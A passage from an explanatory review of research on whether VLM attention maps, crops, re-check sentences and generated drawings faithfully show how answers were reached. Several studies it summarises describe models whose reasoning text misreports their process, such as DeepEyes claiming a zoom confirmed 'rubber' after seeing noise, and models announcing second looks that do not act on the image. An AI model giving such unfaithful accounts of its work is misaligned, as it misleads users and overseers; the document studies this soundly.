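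Liu and colleagues also filter their maps. If a cell's value is more than ten times that of every neighbor, they replace it with the neighbors' average, and afterward they blur the whole map. This removes isolated bright spots, which they attribute to patches that resemble the evidence in texture or edges. The filtered map may locate evidence better, but the unfiltered map is still needed to see how the model distributed its attention.

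### Rollout and relevancy

The map from a single position and layer leaves out indirect routes. The word "cube" in the question may collect information from the image in one layer, and the answer position may then read that word in the next. Two methods try to include such routes. A small example with two layers shows how they work:

| Layer | Position | Attends to | Weight | Gradient of the score for "brown" |
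|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cube" | brown cube | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | "cube" | floor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | answer | "cube" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | answer | brown cube | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | answer | floor | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Each position places the rest of its weight on itself, with a gradient of zero. In layer 1, all other tokens attend only to themselves.

Rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the attention weights along each route and adds the products. It first halves each token's attention weights and assigns the remaining half to the token itself, because a token keeps its old content when a layer adds to it. The brown cube gets 0.05 directly and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 through the word "cube", or 0.17 in total. The floor gets 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.115.

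Rollout assumes an even split, but the share of old content a token keeps varies. It also doesn't account for what the tokens contain or which word the model chose. Its map for "brown" would be the same if the model had written "gray" from the same attention weights.

Relevancy, introduced by Chefer, Gur and Wolf in 2021, does take the chosen word into account. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the score for "brown", sets negative products to zero, averages the heads and combines the layers:

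`R ← R + Ā × R`

`Ā` contains the averaged products for one layer. `R` collects the result and starts with each token relevant only to itself. In the example, the brown cube gets 0.05 directly and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 through the word "cube". The floor loses its direct contribution because its gradient is negative, and keeps only 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006.

| Map | Brown cube | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the answer position, layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
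| Rollout | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Relevancy | 0.29 | 0.01 |

The plain attention map is brightest on the floor, while the other two are brightest on the cube. But relevancy discards evidence against the chosen word. It also uses gradients, which describe only the effect of very small changes, so it may not predict what happens when someone removes the region entirely.

### Why these maps are not a bottleneck

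TbD-net multiplies most image features by a mask before the next module uses them, but no later step in a VLM uses the averaged attention map. Each head uses its own attention weights to retrieve its own content, so overwriting the attention for a single word in LLaVA-1.5-7B would require changing 1,024 sets of attention weights, one per head.

The visual information may also have reached the text before the model gets to the answer. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested this on 400 multiple-choice questions. The study selected 100 attention heads, blocked their view of the image at certain positions and scored how much the model relied on that view. For the two sets of heads selected by their attention from the question, blocking at the question and answer options gave scores of 0.140 for one set and 0.049 for the other, at least as high as blocking at every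 position. Blocking only at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer letter, left the score within 0.003 of zero.

A map of the answer would use the attention weights at the last position. For these heads, it would show weights that had little effect on the answer. Other heads could still take information from the image at that position, so the experiment doesn't show that attention there never matters.

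Tokens also retain information from layer to layer, so information that the answer position picks up in layer 10 is still available in layer 25, even if the layer 25 map highlights something else. According to *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, attention in LLaVA-1.5 narrows sharply at layer 2, changes little for about 28 layers and spreads out again at the end. A late map may therefore reveal little about when the model took in the visual information.

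Between the attention steps, a transformer processes each token separately, and attention maps do not show this processing. The same study measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. At the layer where visual information had its greatest effect, the separate processing accounted for 48% to 82% of the growth in this lead, depending on the model.

An image token can contain information about other parts of the image, because the vision encoder in these models is a transformer and patches exchange information before the language model receives them. The token for a patch of floor could contain the color of a cube elsewhere in the image. If the answer position attends to that token, the attention map highlights the floor, although painting over the cube would change the answer.

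### Attention sinks

Kang and colleagues described attention sinks in *See What You Are Told* (2025). These are image tokens that receive a lot of attention in a vision-language model although they are irrelevant to the text. A common explanation is that softmax weights have to add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and a token with little content of its own affects the head's output least.

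Suppose a head gives a sink a weight of 0.40 and reads content of size 0.05 from it, and gives the brown cube a weight of 0.05 and reads content of size 2 from it. The sink contributes 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02 and the cube contributes 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. The sink is eight times as bright as the cube in the map but contributes a fifth as much.

Sinks may also cause some of the isolated bright spots that Liu and colleagues filter out. One can test for them by asking several unrelated questions about the same image. A spot that stays bright for all of them is probably a sink, while one that brightens only for questions about the cube is more likely to be related to the cube.

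### Five kinds of map on the same model

*AnswerMap* tested attention maps alongside several alternatives, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. In one test, the model had to give the coordinates of an object described in words. Each map was scored by AUC, here the probability that it ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell. The other test, a deletion test, grayed out the eight highest of the map's 64 cells and counted how many correct answers changed. The questions came from GQA and TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs.

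| Map | AUC at the model's point | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Relevancy | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

An AUC of 0.38 means the cell the model pointed to usually got less attention than a random cell. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, because the map's average position hardly moved when the target moved.

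They call the selected layer the best of the model's 36, but the last layer has a higher AUC, so they evidently ranked the layers by some other measure. The selected layer beats the last on only one of the four measures they publish, the correlation between the map's average position and the model's point (0.224 compared with −0.036). Another layer may therefore score well above 0.38.

The result also depends on the model, so a single AUC can't represent attention maps in general. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634, the highest of the baselines run on that model but far below the 0.823 of the researchers' own method. Liu and colleagues' much higher scores don't contradict these results, because they came from other models, several layers and a comparison with human boxes.

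The researchers' conclusion that attention fails both tests is too harsh for TextVQA. On that dataset, deleting the region attention marked changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random region, and with 400 questions, a gap of more than ten points is unlikely to be chance. On GQA, attention did no better than the random control. Relevancy did much better than attention on both datasets, so weighting by gradients recovered information that the attention weights alone did not show.

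The researchers' own method uses the model's answers instead of its attention. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip separately and asks whether the thing in question is there. The value of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column, so 0.9 for the row and 0.8 for the column give 0.72. The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it also works on models whose weights aren't public, and the researchers demonstrated it on GPT-6-sol.

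Multiplying rows and columns can create false marks. If matching objects are at row 2, column 3 and at row 6, column 7, the map also marks row 2, column 7 and row 6, column 3. Relations are a likely weakness too, because the strip with the brown cube may not contain the sphere that should be to its left.

The researchers were testing their own method, and the pointing test favors it because both the strips and the pointing request require the model to locate something. Agreement between them therefore partly measures how consistently the model answers the same question. The map also comes from 16 separate runs, not the one that produced the answer. It shows where the model can find the object, but not necessarily how the model reached its answer.

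The deletion test is fairer, but the strips' lead over occlusion on it is small. Occlusion works by covering parts of the image, so it should do well at deletion. On three other models, the two methods were within a point of each other. The strips' main practical advantage is that they need 16 runs per map instead of 65.

In one of the paper's checks, the researchers removed the whole image, and the model could still answer some TextVQA questions correctly. For these questions, deleting the region marked by their own map changed 22.0% of the answers, compared with 2.4% for a random region. A changed answer therefore shows that the model uses a region when the image is present, but the model may still be able to answer without the image.

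Averages like these can also hide differences between questions. According to *AnswerMap*, a 2026 study by Song and colleagues found that the faithfulness of attention in VLMs varies from input to input. For many inputs, no attended region was necessary by itself. This can happen when the evidence appears in several places or when the model doesn't need the image. The average result on the deletion test may therefore not show whether an attention map is informative for a particular question.

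### Faithfulness and correctness

Readers can't always tell from a faithful attention map whether the model's answer is right, because the map for a wrong answer may look just as sharp as the map for a correct one.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* tested whether attention patterns are related to correctness, and whether models depend on the image patches they attend to, in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens, then measured how evenly it was spread and how many separate regions it formed. Across 3,090 questions, these two measures had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.012 and 0.001). However, masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma.

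These results are compatible, because a model can rely on a region and still misinterpret it. But the masking result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the study doesn't report the effect of masking a random 30% of the patches. Covering nearly a third of a photograph would probably reduce accuracy somewhat wherever the patches were.

The near-zero correlations also combine different types of question. Attention was sharply focused on the right object in about 15% of a sample of LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers. It was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers, mostly because questions such as "Is this a rainy day?" were about the whole scene. The researchers note that these cases pull the correlation in opposite directions. A more useful relationship might exist within a single type of question.

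Other signals did predict whether an answer was right. On POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the image, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Sampling ten answers and checking how many agreed gave 0.78 to 0.81. The spread of attention gave about 0.50, no better than guessing.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* reports the same pattern, but it and the other paper should count as one study, not as independent confirmation. Its nine authors include all seven from the other paper. The two papers share a code repository and a set of 3,090 questions, and they report identical correlations and masking losses.

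The strips in *AnswerMap* were more useful for detecting errors. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, and in 223 of these cases the object was absent. The highest value in the map distinguished correct from false "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.833. But each value comes from asking the model whether the object is in a strip, so the success may come more from asking the same question 16 more times, much like sampling several answers, than from drawing a map.

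### Attention on the right region, wrong answer

In one example from *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog in an image was wearing a red collar. The dog was wearing one, and the model's attention formed a single sharp spot on the dog, but it answered "no". In another, LLaVA-1.5 was asked to count the baseball players in an image with three. Its attention formed three separate regions, but it answered "four" with 92% confidence. A user who trusted the maps would probably have accepted the first answer, but could have caught the second mistake by counting the bright regions.

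*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes two types of error that models make when identifying differences between images. In the first, which it calls perceptual blindness, attention largely misses the region where the images differ and the model guesses. In the second, attention is on the right region but the model's text gives the wrong attribute. An attention map could help a user notice the first type of error but not the second.

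The researchers interpret the second type as the model overriding visual evidence with a plausible explanation. The map alone can't establish this, since the model may have misread the attribute in the first place. The dog example provides better evidence, because the researchers also converted the model's activations at each layer into scores for possible answers. The score for "yes" rose over the first ten layers and then fell behind by layer 14, so the model seems to have picked up signs of the collar and then lost them.

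To get models to use the evidence they attend to, Liu and colleagues dimmed the parts of the image that received little attention in the selected layers and asked the question again. Exact matches with the correct answer rose from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% for Gemma 3 27B.

This suggests that the attention maps contain useful information that the models had not fully used. But another method, which finds the region with Grad-CAM, reached 77.9% on the same Qwen model, so most of the gain doesn't require attention maps. The comparison also lacks a version that highlights random regions, which would show how much of the gain depends on which region is highlighted.

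LLaVA-NeXT 7B had the largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%. This gain is not evidence about the model's own attention, because the researchers had memory problems when extracting it and highlighted the images using maps from Qwen2.5-VL instead.

### When masking the attended region has a large effect

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports the strongest positive result. Its model scored 83.8% on V* Bench, which asks about small details in large images. Masking the regions the model attended to lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points, to 77.7%.

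Unlike an ordinary VLM, this model has a separate small network, called the visual grounder, for attending to the image. The model first writes a premise or a smaller question to check. The visual grounder then adjusts a set of trainable vectors to the premise and uses them to attend over the image features. The model inserts the resulting vectors into its own input, writes a rationale and continues until it reaches an answer.

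These maps are easier to interpret because each is labeled by a written premise, much as a module's name served as a label, and nobody has to choose among a thousand attention heads to draw one. The network also learns to use the grounder's output, because training rewards correct answers that depend on it.

But the language model still receives the whole image, so it can answer without the grounder. Even the grounder's output can contain visual information from elsewhere, since the premise that guides it comes from a model that has already seen the image. Masking pixels removes the evidence from both routes. The drop to 36.5% therefore shows that the answers depend on the marked regions, but not that the model got the information through the grounder.

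The training probably explains part of the result. When an answer was correct, the model earned an extra reward if the grounder's attention matched a map from another vision-language model. This taught the grounder to mark regions relevant to the question, and covering those regions would hurt any model that relies on the image.

The benchmark may matter just as much. If a question is about a small object in a large photograph, masking that object removes nearly all the evidence, while a random mask usually misses it. If the question is about the weather, the evidence is spread across the image. The 47.3-point drop is therefore hard to compare with the drops of 8.2 and 11.3 points for LLaVA-1.5 and PaliGemma, which came from different questions and a different type of mask.

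Two experiments could separate these explanations. Masking the same regions in an ordinary VLM's input images would show how much of the drop comes from the questions and the regions alone. Masking them only in the grounder's input features, while the language model still receives the full image, would show how much the answers depend on the grounder. If accuracy then stayed near 83.8%, the model could evidently get the same information from the full image.

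Answers can also depend clearly on attended regions when the model has no separate grounder. *NAS-PO* (2026) trained VLMs with a method that rewards useful patterns of attention, then removed either the 15% of patches with the most attention or the 15% with the least. Removing the most attended patches changed the answer more often, by 31 percentage points. The difference was 13 points in a model trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

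The researchers used this test only for evaluation, so the model couldn't learn to pass it during training. The control is lenient, however, because the least attended patches are probably often empty background. The 13-point gap in the model trained with GRPO suggests that attention has some connection to the answer even without this special training.

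## Crops and second looks as visible reasoning steps

Some current VLMs show their steps without an attention map. They crop and enlarge part of the image, draw an intermediate picture, or write that they will check the image again. These steps invite the same inference as a mask. If a model zooms in on the brown cube in the running question and then writes "brown", a reader would naturally conclude that it read the color from the enlarged picture.

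A crop is easier to interpret than an attention map in one respect, because it is exactly the picture the model received. But the model also keeps the full image, so it can still use information outside the crop, and it may have computed its answer before it received the crop.

### Replacing every crop

A crop-and-zoom model writes some reasoning and then a call that names a region of the image. A program crops and enlarges the region and adds it to the model's input. The model then reasons further and either makes another call or answers.

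Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, intervened on six such models by replacing each region a model selected with a crop of the same shape from a random other place in the image. The table shows accuracy on the 191 multiple-choice questions of V*, the benchmark about small details, with at most 12 calls allowed per question.

| Model | No crops | Own crops | Random crops | Runs with random crops that hit the call limit |
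|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |

DeepEyes zoomed in about once per question, and its accuracy was the same whether it received the right crop, a wrong one or none. In a variant of the test that returned random colored pixels instead of a crop, DeepEyes had to identify a glove's material. It wrote that the glove was probably rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm this. After receiving the noise, it wrote that the glove did match the appearance of rubber, and gave that as its answer. A user who read only the text would think the zoom had confirmed the guess.

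Thyme's result looks similar but means less. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so there were few crops to replace.

Mini-o3's accuracy fell by 64.2 points, but many of its errors were missing answers, so the drop does not by itself show that its answers depend heavily on its crops. Mini-o3 often detected that a crop did not match its request and tried again, which raised its average number of calls from 2.1 to 9.1. Its runs reached the call limit 84.8% of the time, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong.

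To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the test but told each model that reached the limit to answer without making more calls. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6% for Mini-o3, from 30.4% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.2% to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Missing answers explain most of the drop for the two Qwen models but only a fifth of it for Mini-o3.

Wang and colleagues say the rest of the drop is consistent with a loss of useful visual evidence, but note that other reactions may contribute. The loss of evidence can't be the main cause for Mini-o3, because it answers 82.3% of the questions correctly with no crops, only 5.5 points less than with its own crops. The irrelevant crops, or the long record of failed attempts they produced, probably led it to wrong answers. Its answers clearly change with what the crops contain, but the test makes them look more dependent on the evidence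 in those crops than they are.

Results for Qwen3-VL-8B also suggest that a plausible wrong crop does more harm than a missing one. When the program returned black rectangles, accuracy was 61.8%, about twice as high as with random crops. In one example, the model treated the black rectangle as a technical fault and answered from the original image.

### What a single crop adds

Replacing every crop changes the whole run, since each wrong crop affects the calls that follow. To measure the contribution of one crop, Wang and colleagues kept everything before it fixed and compared the next step under the real crop with the next step under a crop from elsewhere in the image.

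They first needed a measure of how strongly the model favors the right answer at a given point. They interrupted the run, added the marker that normally opens the final answer, and read the probability of each answer option. The measure is the gap between the right answer and its strongest competitor:

`gap = p(right answer) − p(most likely wrong answer)`

The Visual Evidence Gain of a crop is the change in this gap after the real crop minus the change after the other crop:

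`Visual Evidence Gain = (gap after real crop − gap before) − (gap after other crop − gap before)`

Suppose the gap for "brown" is 0.20 before the call, 0.70 after a crop of the brown cube and 0.55 after a crop of bare floor. The cube crop raised the gap by 0.50, but the floor crop raised it by 0.35 even though it doesn't show the cube's color. The Visual Evidence Gain is the difference, 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

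The subtraction is necessary because a call can affect the answer regardless of which picture comes back. For example, writing "let me zoom in on the brown cube to confirm" may by itself make "brown" more likely as the next answer. Both versions contain the same text and call, and both receive a picture of the same shape, so the subtraction removes the effect of making the call and leaves the effect of the picture's content.

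For DeepEyes, this effect was large. The averages on V* were:

| Model | Change after the real crop | Change after another crop | Visual Evidence Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes has the largest improvement in the first column, but 87% of that improvement also occurred with a crop from the wrong place, compared with almost none of the improvement for Qwen3-VL-8B.

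The average gain also depends on when the model makes the call. For Mini-o3, it was 0.104 for the first crop and 0.011 for crops from the fourth onward. Most of the later crops contributed little, even though a long series of them may look thorough.

One of the measure's two weaknesses is that the gap before the call appears twice in the formula and cancels, so the measure compares the real crop only with a misleading one, not with having no crop. If the gap is 0.90 before the call, stays at 0.90 after the real crop and falls to 0.60 after a misleading one, the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.30, even though the real crop added nothing. Averaging over three random crops, as the researchers did, makes the result more stable but doesn't remove this problem.

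The other weakness is that the researchers read the probabilities immediately after the crop, before the model had written anything about it. A crop that helps only after further reasoning, such as one of a sign whose text the model must first copy out, could score too low. The researchers therefore describe the measure as a local estimate that doesn't capture a crop's full effect on the final answer.

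### Runs that call without looking

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to label a whole run "calling without looking" if the gap was already above 0.95 before the first crop, or if no crop had a Visual Evidence Gain of at least 0.01. On V*, this applied to 72.8% of DeepEyes's runs, 34.6% of Mini-o3's and 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

The label covers two rather different situations, and the published counts make it possible to separate them:

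| Share of runs | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| Already confident of the right answer before the first crop | 29% | 20% | 65% |
| Not yet confident, but no crop helped | 43% | 14% | 5% |
| A crop helped, and the model stopped in time | 8% | 45% | 21% |
| A crop helped, but the model kept calling too long | 0% | 10% | 3% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B called without looking in nearly the same share of runs, but for different reasons. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly zoomed in on things it had already recognized. Those calls were unnecessary, but the model might still have used the crop if it had needed to. Its Visual Evidence Gain averaged 0.55 in runs where the gap was not yet above 0.95. DeepEyes often had room to improve but gained little from the crop even then, with an average of 0.10.

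In both situations, a user should not cite the crop as the reason for the answer. When a model was already confident, replacing the crop with an irrelevant one made almost no difference on average. The written reasoning also supports this, since it already named the final answer before the call in about 58% of the runs that called without looking, compared with about 28% of the runs in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

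The label "calling without looking" fits some runs badly because it depends only on whether any crop helped. If every crop in a run pushed the model toward a wrong answer, the highest Visual Evidence Gain is negative and the run gets this label. In Qwen3-VL-8B's incorrect runs, the highest value averaged −0.43, so the content of those crops had a strong effect. The model answered only about 9% of the questions wrongly, so these runs are few, but they are the ones someone investigating an error would examine.

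The researchers also found that most of the accuracy gained by using crops came from runs in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these runs contributed 7.6 points, and the other groups slightly lowered the total gain to 6.9. But the grouping makes such a result likely, because a crop counts as helpful only if it raises the model's preference for the right answer, and runs with such crops tend to end correctly.

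The study examined only cropping and zooming, and tools that read text or outline objects might give different results. All six models have public weights. The researchers could not test closed models such as OpenAI's o3, because Visual Evidence Gain requires access to the model's token probabilities and the replacement test requires control over what the tool returns. The contrast between DeepEyes and Mini-o3 on V* also appeared when the researchers repeated the grouping on 800 questions from another benchmark, HR-Bench-4K, where 85.6% of DeepEyes runs and 25.8% of Mini-o3 runs called without looking.

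The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards only the final answer. A run that ignores its crop gets the same reward as one that uses it, as long as both answers are correct. The study did not test this explanation, which would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

### Announcing a second look

VLMs that write long reasoning often include a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the figure again." No crop accompanies it, so the reader has no other evidence that the model looked again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such sentences with a method called VisualSwap.

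The model first reasons about an image and reaches an answer. The researchers then replace the image with a similar one that has a different correct answer, for example by changing an angle's label from 60° to 50°. They add the sentence about checking the figure to the model's own text and let the model continue. The model processes the new image from scratch, so it has access to the new information, but its earlier reasoning still describes the old image. If the model really checks the figure, it should detect the conflict and correct its answer.

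The test set has 800 image pairs, mostly diagrams, charts and mathematical problems. Five volunteers each examined 50 pairs and found the relevant difference every time.

As a control, the researchers also put the request to look again in a new user message. In a separate experiment, they replaced the image with an unrelated one and had another model judge from the response whether the tested model had detected the change. The table covers the four models given all of these tests. "Thinking" marks the versions that write long reasoning before answering.

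| Model | Accuracy on the new image alone | Accuracy after the model's own sentence | Accuracy after a user's request | Unrelated image noticed, own sentence | Unrelated image noticed, user's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 69.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% | 53.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 70.4% | 96.8% |
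| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% | 35.6% | 98.3% |

The largest Thinking model failed to notice an unrelated image in almost two thirds of cases, but noticed it nearly every time when a user asked it to look again. The model could therefore see the change and had room for it in its context, but when it announced a second look itself, it usually didn't act on what the image showed.

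Shi and colleagues report this model's drop as 54.6 points. They define the baseline as accuracy on the new images, but the published baseline of 88.8% matches accuracy on the original images. Measured against accuracy on the new images, the drop is 50.3 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

In the main test, the researchers inserted the sentence themselves, and a model might respond differently to an inserted sentence than to one it wrote. So they also swapped the image at points where a model had written such a sentence on its own, and inserted the sentence only when it hadn't. Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking's accuracy was almost the same, at 35.3%.

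The model's earlier text seems to keep it from changing its first answer. On the MathVista part of the test, the model answered 75.0% of the questions correctly when the researchers kept only the first quarter of its earlier reasoning, and 29.5% when they kept all of it. Of the 675 original questions it had answered correctly, it got 447 wrong after the exchange.

Relying on earlier text can be reasonable. Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so a model's earlier note that an angle is 60° is some evidence of its size. The test can't establish that the model ignored the image, because the model may have registered the new angle but given more weight to the old text. But a user who reads "let me check the figure again" wants to know whether the check could have corrected a mistake, and in most of these cases it did not.

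Training a model to reflect does not necessarily help. VL-Rethinker-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to encourage self-reflection, scored 51.3% on the new images alone and 27.5% after the exchange. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, fell from 49.5% to 29.4%.

The main test can't be run on closed models because their interfaces don't let users insert text into an unfinished response. Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 86.1% when a user asked for a second look, close to its normal 88.5%, but this result doesn't show how it behaves when it announces a second look on its own.

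### More attention during reflection

In *Reflect to Inform*, Lv, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a more favorable conclusion from the model's attention. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write a separate reflection block in which it reconsiders its first reasoning and looks for details it missed, without receiving a crop or new image. Its accuracy on V* rose from 76.4% to 83.8%.

Lv and colleagues plotted the average attention to the image tokens as the model wrote. Attention to the image faded as the text grew longer in the original model, but rose sharply inside the reflection block in the trained model. In one example, where the model had to name the color of a dustpan, its attention was scattered over the background during the first reasoning and concentrated on the dustpan during reflection, and it then corrected its answer. The researchers read the rise in attention as proof that the model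 re-examines the image.

VisualSwap shows why that inference is unsafe. Shi and colleagues measured attention to the image over the 100 tokens before and after a request to look again, using 100 cases. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, their attention score rose from 1.35 to 2.41 after the model's own request. A plot of this rise would suggest that the model had examined the image again, but it answered correctly only about a third of the time in that test.

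Shi and colleagues consider the increase too small to matter and point to the larger increase after a user's request, from 0.65 to 2.85 in the same layer. But much of the difference arises because attention started lower in the user-request case. Two layers later, attention reached 1.20 after the model's own sentence and 1.21 after the user's request, although accuracy was 34.1% in the first case and 85.4% in the second. The amount of attention in these layers is therefore a poor indicator of whether a second look succeeded.

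The amount of attention still has some effect. When the researchers doubled the attention weights on all image tokens after the exchange, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is better evidence than a plot because it comes from an intervention. But accuracy remained well below the 75.8% the model reaches on the new images alone, so more attention does not ensure that the model uses what it sees.

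The training in *Reflect to Inform* gives a further reason for caution. A reflection was rewarded if a language model judged that it went back to the image and added new visual information, but the language model received only the text. A reflection could therefore be rewarded for describing a relevant-sounding detail that was not in the image. A separate reward for correct answers discouraged this only when the invented detail led to a wrong answer.

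After this training, reflections that added nothing new almost disappeared. As with masks trained to match human regions, this mainly shows that the training achieved its target. The higher accuracy on V* is evidence of a better model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, since the model also trained on many new questions, including about 20,000 from a V* dataset. A more direct test would be to swap the image just before the reflection block. If the trained model then corrected its answer more often than the original model, the reflections would be doing what their text describes.

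### Leaving out a generated image

Some models draw pictures as part of their reasoning. ThinkMorph, for instance, can draw a path onto a maze and then read the moves off the drawing. The model may have found the answer without using the picture, even though the picture looks like a worked solution.

In *Sketch, Don't Paint*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting the model continue without the drawing, while keeping the question, the input image and all the text before the drawing the same. They call the drawings for a task causal if omitting them lowers accuracy, decorative if it makes no significant difference, and harmful if it raises accuracy. On four of the tasks, they also replaced the drawing with a gray canvas or random noise.

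| Task | With drawing | Omitted | Gray canvas | Random noise | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSP (mazes) | 72.2% | 24.2% | 23.5% | 20.3% | causal |
| VisPuzzle (jigsaws) | 71.8% | 71.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% | decorative |
| BLINK-Jigsaw | 63.3% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 59.3% | decorative |
| MMVP (visual details) | 81.3% | 81.0% | 79.3% | 73.0% | decorative |
| ChartQA (charts) | 75.7% | 74.8% | – | – | decorative |
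| V* | 58.1% | 64.9% | – | – | harmful |

The maze result is strong evidence that ThinkMorph uses its drawings on that task. Omitting an expected picture could disrupt the model on any task, but it did little or no harm on the other five. The gray canvas gave almost the same accuracy as omission, so the content of the drawing mattered, not merely the presence of an image.

"Decorative" describes the drawings' average effect on a task, so some individual answers may still depend on them. This seems rare on the jigsaws and MMVP, where ThinkMorph gave the same answer with and without the drawing in 95% to 97% of cases. On BLINK-Jigsaw, it wrote its answer before drawing in 41% of cases, and when it answered early on this task or on MMVP, it kept that answer 98% of the time. On ChartQA, only 78.6% of answers were the same with and without the drawing. Most of the mismatches are probably due to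 chance, since repeated runs without drawings agreed with one another only 86% of the time.

The column for random noise shows why omission and replacement can give different results. On MMVP, omitting the drawing lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, but replacing it with noise lowered it by 8.3. The model answers almost as well without the drawing, but a bad picture in its place can lead to wrong answers. Someone who had tested only with noise would have concluded that the drawings contributed to the answers. The same difference appeared in Mini-o3, which did well without crops and badly with wrong ones.

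Whether the drawings are causal also depends on the model. Bagel-Zebra-CoT, which builds on the same underlying model as ThinkMorph, scored 52.9% on V* with its drawings and 40.3% without them, so its drawings were causal on that benchmark. A test on one model therefore can't show whether another model's drawings matter, even on the same questions.

How finished a drawing looks also doesn't indicate how much the model relied on it. Image generators of this kind start from random noise and refine it step by step. ThinkMorph normally takes 49 steps, but those after the eighth mostly refine the texture. When Lu and colleagues allowed only eight steps, the result was a rough sketch, but accuracy on the mazes was 69.7%, not significantly below the 72.2% for finished drawings. The sketch led to the same sequence of moves as the finished drawing in 65.8% of cases, while two finished drawings from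 different starting noise led to the same sequence in 61.2%.
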